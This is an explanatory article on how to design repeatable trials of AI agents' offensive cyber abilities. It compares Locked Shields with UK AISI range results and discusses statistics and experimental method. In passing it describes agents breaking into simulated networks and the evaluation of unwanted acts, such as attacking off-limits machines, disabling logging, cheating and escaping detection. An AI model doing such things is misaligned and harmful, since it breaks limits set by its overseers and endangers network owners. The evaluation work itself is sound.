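# One-off military cyber exercises and repeated statistical trials of AI agents

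## How a cyber exercise and a trial of an AI agent work

A military cyber exercise is a scheduled event, used mainly for training, in which teams of people attack and defend computer networks that the organisers have built for it. The teams play one long scenario, usually once, while the organisers steer events and judge the outcome. A trial of an AI agent uses similar networks for measurement. Evaluators give an AI model the task of breaking into a network and let it work without help. They then return the network to its starting state and repeat the task, often ten times, before doing the same with the next model.

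Both activities need a cyber range, a closed network of real or virtual machines where people or software can carry out attacks without harming outside systems. Both also need a scenario, which sets out the network, its weaknesses, the attacker's initial access and goal, and any scripted events. An organisation that owns a range for exercises therefore has most of the equipment for a trial. Its scenario, rules and staffing are less suitable, because they were designed for people who would play once.

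### Locked Shields

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn, Estonia, runs the largest exercise of this kind, Locked Shields, every year. It is a live-fire exercise, in which attackers break into running machines, whereas in a tabletop exercise they would only describe what they might do. The 2026 edition had more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations, in 16 multinational teams (Kovacs, *Locked Shields 2026*, 2026). The first edition, in 2010, had 60 participants from four nations. According to SecurityWeek's *From 60 to 4,000* (2025), 450 planners and developers prepared the 2025 edition with more than 25 industry partners, and 17 teams defended more than 8,000 systems against more than 8,000 attacks. Divided evenly, that would be about 470 systems per team.

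*Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (2022), written by people who had helped to organise the exercise, describes it in detail. In the scenario, tension grows between two fictional island countries in the northern Atlantic, Berylia and Crimsonia, until Crimsonia attacks Berylia's critical infrastructure and spreads disinformation on simulated social media. The defending blue teams play rapid-response teams sent to help Berylia, while the attacking red team acts for Crimsonia.

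Each blue team receives a network with the same arrangement of machines and connections, which in the story belongs to a different area of Berylia. The machines range from office workstations to systems that control physical equipment. The team has one day to get to know its network, followed by two days of attacks, each day in two phases. The red team usually attacks the confidentiality and integrity of the blue teams' systems first, by reading or altering what it should not, and tries to knock services offline only at the very end. Meanwhile, the blue team has to keep its services running, repair damage, write regular situation reports and solve forensic puzzles. It also has to respond to injects, which are events or messages that the exercise staff introduce during play, such as a legal question about an incident with a deadline for the answer.

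Three more teams are made up of organisers. The green team builds and runs the underlying infrastructure. The yellow team follows the overall situation and evaluates the blue teams' reports. The white team, known generally as a white cell, controls the exercise. In Locked Shields, some of its members also act as ordinary users of the blue teams' systems. They check by hand whether email or a website still works, and open a support ticket when it does not. If the red team wants a user to open a malicious file, it asks one of these simulated users to do so, and the deception is assumed to have worked. Other members investigate irregularities. They may award a bonus to a team that lost points through a fault in the infrastructure, or penalise one that set up a dummy service to pass the automatic checks while users had no working service.

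These duties rest on human judgement, which makes the exercise fairer and more instructive for the people in it. When a team suffers a technical fault, staff can compensate the team immediately without stopping the event. But conditions then depend partly on what the staff decide that day. The practice with malicious files is a partial exception, since it removes one source of chance, which is whether a user falls for the trick.

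Locked Shields ranks teams by points, which come from a mixture of automatic checks and human marking. In 2026 the three highest-scoring teams were France with Sweden, Latvia with Singapore, and Germany with Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland. The exercise director, Dan Ungureanu, told SecurityWeek in 2025 that such results should not be read as a measure of a country's readiness, because the teams differ in composition and goals each year and the exercise runs for a limited time. It is also hard to check a result by having a team play again. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* reports that the organisers considered testing participants before and after the event, a standard way to measure learning, but dropped the idea because they had limited access to the teams and repeating such a complex set of hands-on tasks was not feasible.

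### A trial on "The Last Ones"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. It first asked models questions in a chat window. Later it used capture-the-flag challenges, small self-contained puzzles in which the solver must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text, the flag. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute then moved to its own cyber ranges because the puzzles lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly. An intruder in a real company has to link dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that can do each step alone may still fail to complete the whole sequence.

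In "The Last Ones", one of these ranges, the scenario is an attack on a simulated corporate network of four subnets and about 20 hosts, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped to design and build the ranges in this research, according to an acknowledgement from AISI in the firm's *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

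The attacker begins with access to the network and has to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this involves reconnaissance, exploitation of weaknesses, theft of passwords and other credentials, lateral movement (using one compromised machine to reach the next) and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The 32 steps fall into nine milestones, which are defined points in the scenario. Evaluators can check whether each milestone was completed, so they can measure how far an unfinished attempt got.

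A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to attack a network. The scaffold is the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and control loop. The model and scaffold together form the agent. For The Last Ones, AISI used a simple scaffold of a common type called ReAct, short for "reason and act". The model writes a plan for its next step and issues a command. The scaffold runs the command on a machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that includes security testing tools, and returns the output to the model, which then writes its next command. The record of a long attack soon exceeds the amount of text a model can process at once, so the scaffold periodically condenses earlier parts.

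A run is one attempt by one agent. It starts fresh and ends when the agent reaches the goal or uses up its token budget. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models process, and the budget caps how many the model may process in one run. On The Last Ones the cap is 100 million. According to AISI, a run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, two Anthropic models, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Ten runs with either Opus model thus cost about $850 in model fees, excluding the cost of building and hosting the range.

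In a trial of an AI agent, a specification that the evaluators write beforehand takes the place of the white cell in Locked Shields. Nobody sends injects or grants compensation during a run. AISI has released software for writing these specifications, Inspect Cyber, which lets researchers create variants of one evaluation, for instance with different instructions to the agent, and verify that a solution exists.

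The ranges that AISI used to test AI agents in the spring of 2026 had no active defenders or defensive tooling. Agents were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company, so they could scan every machine without trying to avoid detection. For this reason, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks where the attacker already has access.

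### The results of 2026

That post reports the first complete solution of The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten runs, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Only the newest models generally got ten runs at the full budget. Several older models had five, and the two oldest never went beyond 10 million tokens.

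AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, that is, a version saved at a later point in the model's development. As AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May, this version solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. The public name had not changed, so anyone who quotes a success rate for "Mythos Preview" has to say which checkpoint produced it. (A success rate is the share of runs that reach the stated goal.)

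Two success counts have been reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave 2 of 10 runs, from AISI's first announcement at the end of April. The May post gives 3 of 10 and does not explain the change. The later figure is preferable, but ten runs per model are too few to estimate the true success rate precisely, as the confidence intervals will show.

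AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", is an attack on an industrial control system, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes as having seven steps. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint never completed it, and the later one did so in 3 of 10 runs. The early failure is weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because AISI reports that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range. To learn where an agent got stuck, evaluators have to read the record of what it did, because a count of completed runs doesn't show this.

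| Range and model | Completed runs |
|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (first reported as 2 of 10) |
| Cooling Tower, Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | none |
| Cooling Tower, Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 |

Newer models soon overtook these. In AISI's July 2026 comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI had meanwhile begun building harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest, "Zero Energy".

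Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route that its designers laid for the attacker to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network that went through a security design review and is meant to test whether a model can discover a way in by itself. The network has three separate Windows directories, for the corporate, management and research parts of a fictional company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists its protections, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic protection software on the machines. Still, no security team, human or AI, responds to alarms. The agent starts on a Kali Linux machine without any login for the company's network and has to recover the stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password in the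 research part.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that ran to the end, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which led on The Last Ones in July, failed every time. A range can therefore show a large difference between two models that would score the same on an easier or harder one, so a success rate means little without the name of the range.

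The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The median for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours and $429. Some news reports gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time as "just over five hours", but Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* makes clear that this was its fastest run.

The two Astra models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, which leaves little doubt that they can solve this range. The runs do not settle what the range tested, because AISI had intended the agents to break into the company's outward-facing hosts first, and a configuration error in a router let them reach internal services from their starting machine without doing so. AISI's review had missed the error, and since every run started from the same faulty network, more runs would have repeated it. AISI plans to correct it and to test two starting positions,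 one outside the network and one inside. Models solved the range the first time AISI used it, although it had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

### Parallel plays and repeated runs

The two activities compare as follows, with the 2026 edition of Locked Shields on one side and The Last Ones on the other.

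| | Locked Shields | Trial on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Train defenders and practise cooperation | Estimate how far an agent can carry an intrusion, and compare models |
| Participants | More than 4,000 people, with 16 competing teams | One agent at a time on each copy of the network, no defenders |
| Length | One day of familiarisation, two days of attacks | Until the agent reaches the goal or has used 100 million tokens |
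| Number of plays | One per team | Ten runs for most recent models |
| Who judges | Exercise staff, helped by automatic checks | Evaluators, by steps and milestones fixed beforehand |
| Records kept | Scores, team reports, participants' feedback | Steps completed at each level of token use, transcripts of the agent's work |

Sixteen different teams play in parallel, each on its own copy of the same network, and no team plays twice. The sixteen plays are therefore not repetitions of one experiment.

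A little notation shows what is missing. Write the result of team *i* in its *j*-th play as

y_ij = m + t_i + e_ij

where m is the average result on this scenario, t_i is how much better or worse than average the team is, and e_ij is everything that varies from one play to the next: a lucky guess, a typing error, an attacker who happens to try another door first. Locked Shields supplies only the first play of each team. The organisers observe the sum t_i + e_i1 and have no means of splitting it, so a high score may come from a strong team or from a good day. The sixteen results together do say something about m, that is, about how hard the scenario is for teams of this sort. Ten runs by a single agent hold t fixed and let only e vary. Their average estimates how good the agent is on the scenario, and their spread tells how reliable it is.

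The Mythos Preview results show how much the number of attempts can matter. Suppose the two checkpoints' true success rates on The Last Ones are the observed 30% and 60%. If each had made only one attempt, as a team does in an exercise, there would have been a 42% chance (0.6 × 0.7) that the better checkpoint succeeded and the other failed. There would have been a 46% chance of a tie and a 12% chance that the weaker checkpoint came out ahead.

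The teams' members and the scenario change from year to year in Locked Shields, so successive editions do not count as repetitions of the same trial. The 2025 edition added cloud infrastructure, and the organisers planned a new class of special systems for 2026. Replaying a scenario with the same people would not solve the problem, because they would remember where the weaknesses were. An AI agent can start each run with no more knowledge of the network than it had the first time, provided that the evaluators reset the machines, clear the scaffold's memory and do not train the model on earlier runs.

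The blue teams in Locked Shields also depend on one another. Parts of their networks connect to form a shared critical infrastructure, and each team has to cooperate with its neighbours to keep services such as electricity running. This is good training in cooperation, but it means that one team's mistake can lower another's result. Repeated trials require independent runs, in which nothing that happens in one run can affect another.

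Independent runs can still take place at the same time. According to Diario TI, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between 10 and 13 November. Half of the 12 runs took at least 15.4 hours each and the rest took at least 5 hours and 18 minutes each, so running them one after another would have taken at least 124 hours, more than the 96 hours in four days. Some of the runs must therefore have overlapped, presumably on separate copies of the network. This would look much like the sixteen networks of Locked Shields, except that the same agent worked on every copy.

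## Deciding what question the range must answer

A range owner may need one run or several hundred, depending on what the owner wants to find out. A ministry may only want to know whether any AI agent could take over a network like its own. A company may have to choose between two models, and a developer may worry that its agent will attack machines its instructions put off limits. All three could use the same range, but they need different evidence.

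| Question | Example | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Can it be done at all? | Can any agent get from an office computer to the protected database? | One success, checked against the record of the run |
| How often? | In what share of runs does this agent reach the database? | Many independent runs of one scenario |
| How reliably? | Does it succeed nearly every time, even if the network changes a little? | Many runs, spread over variants of the scenario |
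| Which model is better? | Does model A reach the database more often than model B? | Many runs of both models under the same conditions |
| How often does an unwanted act occur? | How often does the agent attack a machine that is off limits? | Enough runs for a rare act to appear, and a definition of the act written beforehand |

The consequences of a success rate depend on who is using the agent. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, which matters to a company that wants it for routine checks of its own defences. An attacker who can retry without alerting anyone needs only one success, and a 30% success rate gives him a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

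Reliability also depends on how an agent's successes are spread across different networks. An agent with an average success rate of 50% may succeed half the time on every network, or always succeed on half of the networks and never on the rest. Evaluators who repeat a single scenario would conclude that the second kind of agent always succeeds or always fails, depending on which network they happened to build.

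Unwanted acts may be rare, so a trial with few runs can easily miss them. If an agent attacks an off-limits machine in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no such attack in ten runs is about 90%. Evaluators also have to give the agent the opportunity by placing an off-limits machine within its reach.

### What one run can show

One success shows that an agent can do a task, provided that the evaluators confirm from the record that it worked without help. The conclusion applies only to the network as it actually was, including the faulty router on Zero Energy.

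For the other questions in the table, one run gives almost no information. Let p be the agent's true success rate, meaning the share of successes in an endless series of runs. The Clopper-Pearson method, the usual exact method for a 95% confidence interval, includes a value of p only if, under that value, there is at least a 2.5% probability of getting at least as many successes as observed and at least a 2.5% probability of getting no more than observed.

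After one success in one run, the chance of that result is p, which must be at least 2.5%, so the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. After one failure, the chance is 1 − p, which must also be at least 2.5%, so the interval runs from 0% to 97.5%. A single success could therefore come from an agent that succeeds once in 40 attempts or from one that never fails. A single failure doesn't show that the task is beyond the agent, since an agent that nearly always succeeds could also fail once.

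When two identical agents get one attempt each, one can appear better by chance. If both succeed in 50% of runs, half the time one will succeed and the other will fail. Counting completed steps helps somewhat, because a run that stopped at step 30 of 32 is better evidence of ability than one that stopped at step 3. But nobody can tell from one run whether the agent usually gets that far.

People can also draw too wide a conclusion from a real success. McCue (2003), in *The Practice of Military Experimentation*, illustrates this with a town that needs a doctor. A stranger says he is one, and the townspeople tell him to prove it by removing a dog's appendix. He does, and they give him the job. Years later another stranger offers, unasked, to prove himself the same way, and they throw him out. The first man's operation was a sample of what a doctor can do because the townspeople chose it, whereas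 the second man chose his own, and it might have been the only one he knew. Similarly, if a developer shows its agent breaking into a network that the developer picked, that might be the only network the agent can break into.

### Why an experiment is not an exercise

McCue, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, had spent four years at the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, which tried out new equipment and tactics in mock battles. He defines an experiment as an event that can have several outcomes, a question that can have several answers, and a matching of outcomes to answers, almost always stated in advance. In his example, the event is dipping litmus paper into a liquid, the question is whether the liquid is an acid or a base, and the matching is that red means acid and blue means base.

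McCue calls an event with only one possible outcome a demonstration. If people decide what the outcome means only after seeing it, the event is an exploration and quite possibly not an experiment.

This definition does not require a control group or a minimum number of trials, so even a single run can qualify. If that run succeeds, it shows that the task can be done. If it fails, the question remains open, so an organisation cannot use one run to establish that the task cannot be done.

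McCue recommends going through all the possible outcomes beforehand as a thought experiment. If every outcome would lead to the same decision, the event is unnecessary. Suppose an organisation wants to know whether an agent succeeds in more than half of its runs. It plans ten runs and will accept an answer only if the whole 95% interval lies on one side of 50%. Nine or ten successes then mean yes, none or one means no, and anything from two to eight is inconclusive. If the agent's true success rate is 60%, the chance of an inconclusive result is 95%. The organisation can work this out before spending any money, then plan more runs or ask a less demanding question.

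McCue repeats throughout his text that "an experiment is not an exercise". He traces the point to Morse and Kimball's *Methods of Operations Research* (1946), an early book on applying science to military operations. Morse and Kimball proposed operational experiments meant mainly to provide quantitative insight rather than training, and warned that these were "of no use whatever if they are dealt with as ordinary tactical exercises". McCue draws on his experience at the laboratory to show in detail how exercise habits can spoil an experiment.

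One such habit is restarting after an early defeat. If the force with the new equipment loses on the first morning, staff may have no choice but to restart, since otherwise the rest of the event would be wasted. The opposing side may then stop trying, because it expects staff to repeat the battle until it loses. Everyone else will tend to remember only the second attempt. McCue regards the early defeat as the more valid result because it came from free play rather than from a staff decision.

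AI evaluators are also tempted to launch another run when an agent gets stuck early. AISI excluded one GPT-6 Astra run from its success count because of an infrastructure fault unrelated to the agent. Such an exclusion is easy to defend if the evaluators wrote down the permitted reasons before they saw any results.

Scripts and instructions can also distort behaviour. McCue found that participants need to be told explicitly what they must do, what they must not do and where they are free to decide. Otherwise, Marines asked to explain a puzzling action will say they thought the staff wanted it. Instructions to an AI agent need the same clarity, especially in a trial about unwanted acts. For example, if evaluators don't specify whether the agent may switch off logging and it does so, they can't tell whether it ignored a limit or only guessed at what they wanted.

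Organizers of military cyber exercises also tolerate some cheating because they see it as a rare chance for participants to be inventive. In most experiments, cheating means that the outcome no longer answers the question being tested. But evaluators studying unwanted acts want to count cheating, so they should record it and let the run continue as long as the agent stays inside the closed range.

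Adjudication, in which staff decide what a simulated weapon has done, can create a result. In the Marine experiments it worked tolerably for hand grenades, because one observer could see both the thrower and the victims. For longer-range weapons, one observer had to radio another, and the delay gave "dead" Marines time to keep shooting. In one experiment the rules did not allow helicopter rockets and guns to miss, and an officer later wrote that these weapons had proved "remarkably effective".

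The simulated users in Locked Shields open malicious files on request, so the exercise can't measure how often an AI agent's deceptive messages would work.

McCue also distinguishes experiments from tests. In a test, people follow a fixed protocol almost regardless of what happens. In one of the laboratory's experiments, a new device for locating targets failed repeatedly, so the team handed it to the manufacturer's representative. He or she got it working within minutes, and the team went on to measure its accuracy. In a strict test, they would have carried on without the repair and concluded that the device didn't work at all. In a trial of AI agents, evaluators should repair whatever fails while they are still finding out whether the scaffold and the range function. Once they start counting runs towards a success rate, they need to start a new series after any repair that could affect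 the result.

### Repetition with human players

Wargames on a map or board are the easiest military events to repeat. Rear Admiral Bradley Fiske, whom McCue quotes, saw this as a large part of their advantage over studying real battles. Highly improbable things can happen in a single battle, whereas a game can be run many times in a short period. McCue also describes a reader who objected when a book called parts of the Battle of Midway improbable, because the battle had come out the same way all six times he read it. The reader was treating repeated readings about one battle as repeated trials.

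Mock battles with troops are much harder to repeat. According to McCue, it is hard to get even five repetitions of most experiments of this kind, far fewer than the number recommended in statistics textbooks. Planners who know an event will be repeated also start planning variations for later rounds, so the rounds no longer measure the same thing. Because participants learn as they go, McCue suggests trying the new equipment first and the old equipment second. Practice then favors the old equipment, so if the new equipment still does better, practice cannot be the reason.

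Planners can learn a great deal by deliberately changing one thing at a time. In a series called Urban Warrior, the laboratory staged several mock battles in built-up areas. In the first, staff treated all artillery and mortar fire as landing exactly where the troops aimed it. In the second, they used dice to give the weapons their real inaccuracy, and the troops hit many civilians and many of their own side while doing little damage to the enemy. In the third, they assumed future weapons that would typically land within one to three metres of the target. Accidental casualties fell enormously, and the effect on the enemy grew.

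The laboratory concluded that greater accuracy would help greatly in cities, which nobody could have learned from the first battle alone. The comparison was imperfect because the same unit played the enemy in the first four experiments and improved with practice, while the attacking troops were new each time. But the defenders' improvement is unlikely to explain why the attackers did better in the third battle. With an AI agent, evaluators could change the network in the same way and repeat each version many times without either side gaining practice.

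### Experiments with live red teams

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to apply experimental method to cyber attack and defence more than twenty years ago. *Lessons learned in using live red teams in IA experiments* (Levin, 2003) reports over a dozen laboratory experiments with live red teams since April 1999. ("IA" stands for information assurance, the protection of information systems.) *DARPA Information Assurance Program dynamic defense experiment summary* (Kewley and Bouchard, 2001) describes experiments that each began with a hypothesis the results could support or refute. In many experiments, the red team took part in every phase and helped generate the data.

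This met McCue's requirement that the question have more than one possible answer, and it exposed defences to people actively trying to get past them. But there were only a dozen or so experiments in four years, and they were of several types, so they were not repetitions of one trial.

A later DARPA project shows more clearly what such work could achieve and what it required. From October 2002 to May 2003, three teams tested two combined defences against distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a victim with traffic until legitimate users can't get through. *Testing A Collaborative DDoS Defense In A Red Team/Blue Team Exercise* (Mirkovic, Reiher and colleagues, 2008) gives a candid account. The blue team were the researchers who had built the defences. The red team came from Sandia National Laboratories and knew the full design. A white team from BBN Technologies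 ran the attacks and collected and analysed the data.

The teams controlled many of the experimental conditions. The blue team could not change its software once the experiment had started. The red team wrote its attacks as scripts, which the white team could rerun unchanged. The white team ran every experiment five times. Four runs used different random seeds, the numbers that determine the pattern of simulated normal traffic, and the fifth reused the first seed to check consistency.

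The teams kept the results of only one run per experiment, so the published figures have no confidence intervals. The four below show how much legitimate traffic reached the victim compared with a period without attack.

| Attack | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple flood with false sender addresses (UDP packets) | 5% | 87% |
| Rolling flood, in which pairs of attacking machines take turns of five seconds | 28% | 85% |
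| Rolling flood combined with half-open connections | 66% | 62% |
| Flood in which helper machines forge the victim's replies | 9% | 10% |

The defence clearly worked against the simple flood, since chance can't plausibly explain a rise from 5% to 87%. It clearly failed against the forged replies, because one of its two components treated them as a sign of normal traffic. That was a valuable discovery, and it took only one successful attack to make. The result for the combined rolling attack is less clear. The share of traffic that got through was four percentage points lower with the defence than without it, and the other four runs might have shown whether the defence caused the drop or it was due to chance.

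Some of the researchers later developed better measures of denial of service, but Mirkovic and colleagues could not apply them to this experiment because nobody had preserved the detailed traffic recordings.

The red team had tuned its attacks on a smaller network at its own institution, and some of them were less effective on the final one. At first it also marked its attack packets for measurement, which made the central router process them differently from normal traffic. After an eight-month project involving four organisations, all three teams wanted to repeat the exercise with improved defences but lacked the time and money.

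Training exercises and competitions look like a cheaper source of data, since they take place anyway. Their organisers already set many of the conditions that matter, such as each team's machines and software, the weaknesses in them and the length of play. Researchers could use the results to test whether a security metric predicts which machines attackers break into, or to measure how much a defence slows attackers down.

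Training takes priority in military cyber exercises, and the staff's interventions change conditions that a researcher would want to hold fixed. In *Towards Better Control of Information Assurance Assessments in Exercise Settings*, Aland therefore proposes adding a few controlled techniques to the usual team activities so that at least some of the data are replicable.

### The case for one-off events

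People who design a trial decide in advance what to look for, and they may overlook something more important. During Urban Warrior, analysts noticed that Marines often "died" while preparing to enter a building, and traced this to the way the Marine Corps had trained them. McCue considers this unplanned discovery arguably more important than all the other findings of the series together. The laboratory then helped to revise the training and tested the idea by running further experiments on the new version.

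Unexpected findings need such checks because nobody designed the event to test them. The "remarkably effective" helicopter weapons were one such finding, and at least part of their effect came from the rules. During another large experiment, staff added an extra event, mostly to satisfy a senior adviser. The result surprised almost everyone, and the analysts could not explain it.

Exercises are also the right place to study cooperation between people, which Locked Shields requires both within and between teams. A trial of an AI agent on an empty network doesn't measure how well an organisation would cooperate. One exercise is more useful than a thousand agent runs for finding out whether a ministry and a power company can work together during an attack.

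A range needs to be realistic only in the ways that affect the answer to its question. In McCue's view, a mock battle need not end as a real one would, as long as its outcome matches the true answer to the question. A range for measuring how an agent moves between machines needs realistic passwords, permissions and software faults, but it can do without simulated news reports. A range for measuring whether an agent escapes notice needs realistic monitoring and someone or something to react to it.

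McCue also says that any experiment must, at a minimum, give analysts more information than they could get by watching an exercise that was already planned. A trial of ten runs that records only success or failure might not meet this standard.

### AI agents in human hacking competitions

Entering an AI agent in a competition for people seems to combine the advantages of both approaches. The event is realistic and has human opponents, and the agent gets a rank that anyone can understand. Palisade Research tried this at two capture-the-flag competitions in March 2025, working with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports the results.

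The first, AI vs. Humans, lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. Of 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19, which showed that AI agents of that time could do such tasks. Ties were broken by speed, so these four agents came 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd. The differences in their ranks reflect only how fast they were that weekend.

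A week after the first event began, three of the same agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger competition with 62 challenges. Of the 8,129 registered teams, 3,994 solved at least one challenge.

| Agent | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 of 20 solved, rank 20 | 20 of 62 solved, rank 859 |
| Palisade's agent based on Claude Code | 19 of 20 solved, rank 21 | 5 of 62 solved, rank 2,496 |
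| Palisade's React&Plan agent | 14 of 20 solved, rank 66 | 2 of 62 solved, rank 3,199 |

CAI and Palisade's Claude Code agent finished one place apart in AI vs. Humans and more than 1,600 places apart in Cyber Apocalypse. Among teams that solved anything, the Claude Code agent fell from the top 13% to worse than the median. Chance may have played a part, but Petrov and Volkov's simpler explanation is that about two thirds of the challenges in Cyber Apocalypse required the solver to interact with another machine over a network, which Palisade had not designed its scaffold to do. All the challenges in AI vs. Humans could run on the solver's own computer. An agent's rank in one event therefore depends heavily on which tasks the organisers chose and how well its scaffold suited them.

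CAI's ranking also depends on which teams are counted. In the first event, it was in the top 5% of registered teams but in the top 13% of teams that solved at least one challenge. Many registered teams may never have tried seriously, so the smaller group is the fairer comparison.

Even so, the competitions supplied human solve times, which a range without people cannot. Petrov and Volkov used the times Hack The Box records for each challenge to estimate that AI agents could solve challenges that took a median participant about an hour. Newer models have long overtaken the agents of March 2025, but the method is still useful because readers can't judge from a success rate alone how hard the task would be for a person.

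Having more teams does not solve the problem of control. In NeuroGrid, a three-day competition run by Hack The Box, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not, according to SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Across all active participants, teams with AI had 3.2 times the solve rate of teams without it. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was only 1.7, with the best AI-assisted teams solving 27% of the challenges and the best human-only teams solving 16%. Lower-ranked teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it.

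These are Hack The Box's own figures, and they describe people working with AI, so they do not measure what an agent can do alone. If teams chose whether to use AI, the more ambitious or experienced ones may have chosen it more often, and part of the 3.2-fold advantage would then come from their ambition or experience. Organisers would have to assign AI to teams at random to separate that part from the effect of AI.

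Organisers could learn much more about the agents themselves, at little extra cost, by entering ten fresh copies of one agent as separate teams that cannot communicate with each other. The human teams would still play only once, but the spread of the ten ranks would show how much an agent's rank depends on luck.

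## Rewriting an exercise scenario so that it can be rerun

Exercise organisers can reuse a network plan, a list of weaknesses and a schedule of injects, but not the decisions someone made during the exercise, such as giving a struggling team another hour on the second afternoon. A range owner who wants fifty comparable runs has to turn such decisions into written rules, most of which software can carry out.

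Exercises for people can already be made partly repeatable. *Lessons Learned From Complex Hands-on Defence Exercises in a Cyber Range*, by Vykopal, Vizvary and colleagues, describes Cyber Czech, a one-day exercise that ran six times between 2015 and 2017 with the same scenario and about 120 learners in total. The red team exploited prepared weaknesses in a fixed order and was allowed no other attacks, so that every blue team faced the same load. Repeating the exercise took much less work than staging it the first time. But only the attackers in Cyber Czech were scripted. In a trial of an attacking agent, the attacker chooses its own actions, and the scripts have to work whatever it does to the network.

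### Replacing what staff do during play

Injects usually follow a timetable that staff adjust as they go. In *CRATE Exercise Control*, Almroth and Gustafsson present a tool that the Swedish Defence Research Agency uses to plan and run its exercises. The white team schedules injects on a timeline, then paces them according to the story and the blue teams' progress. Almroth and Gustafsson also cite a warning from the exercise researchers Seker and Ozbenli that teams can't be compared unless staff perform each inject in the same manner against every team. Adjusting the pace makes this hard, because an inject is not quite the same if it reaches one team early and another late.

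A strict timetable doesn't solve this for AI agents, which work at very different speeds. If an administrator had logged in to a server on Zero Energy 24 hours after the start, at least half of the GPT-6.2 Astra runs would already have ended, while at least half of the GPT-6 Astra runs would still have been going.

The event can instead depend on the agent's actions. For example, the administrator could log in ten minutes after the agent first opens a session on the file server. The trigger should be an entry in the server's log, which is the same for every model, rather than something the agent writes about its plans. This makes the scenario somewhat less realistic, since real administrators don't wait for an intruder to arrive, and a slow agent is no longer at a disadvantage. It also yields less data, because if only four runs in ten reach the file server, ten runs give the evaluators only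 four observations of how the agent reacts. If the scenario tests whether the agent can finish in time, such as before a nightly backup, the event should stay at a fixed time after the start of the run.

Many injects can be removed. A question from a journalist or a request for legal advice, for example, is a task for the defenders that an attacking agent would never see.

The designers need to write rules for how the white cell will respond in each branch they can foresee. One rule might be to restart the mail server 15 minutes after a crash, but at most twice in a run. Such rules lack an experienced referee's judgement, and agents will do things that no rule covers. When that happens, the safest default is to let the run continue, record what happened and change the rules only before the next series of runs, because an improvised ruling would make that run different from the others.

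Even well-written scripts can fail when someone changes the network. Vykopal and colleagues give the example of an automated attack that depends on a file the blue team has moved. An attacking agent causes the same problem when it changes a scripted employee's password. The script could try to log in three times, fail, and then stop for the rest of the run. A real employee would call the help desk, which might expose the intruder.

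Human role-players are hard to replace well with software. When Vykopal and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no traffic generator that imitated typical internet users and was easy to install on their range. Yamin and Katt (2022), in *Modeling and Executing Cyber Security Exercise Scenarios in Cyber Ranges*, report a system that, in the right conditions, took under 40 minutes to set up 400 machines with chosen weaknesses, traffic generators, and emulated attackers and defenders. A scripted user in such a network might read email every half hour, open any attachment from a colleague's address and ignore the rest.

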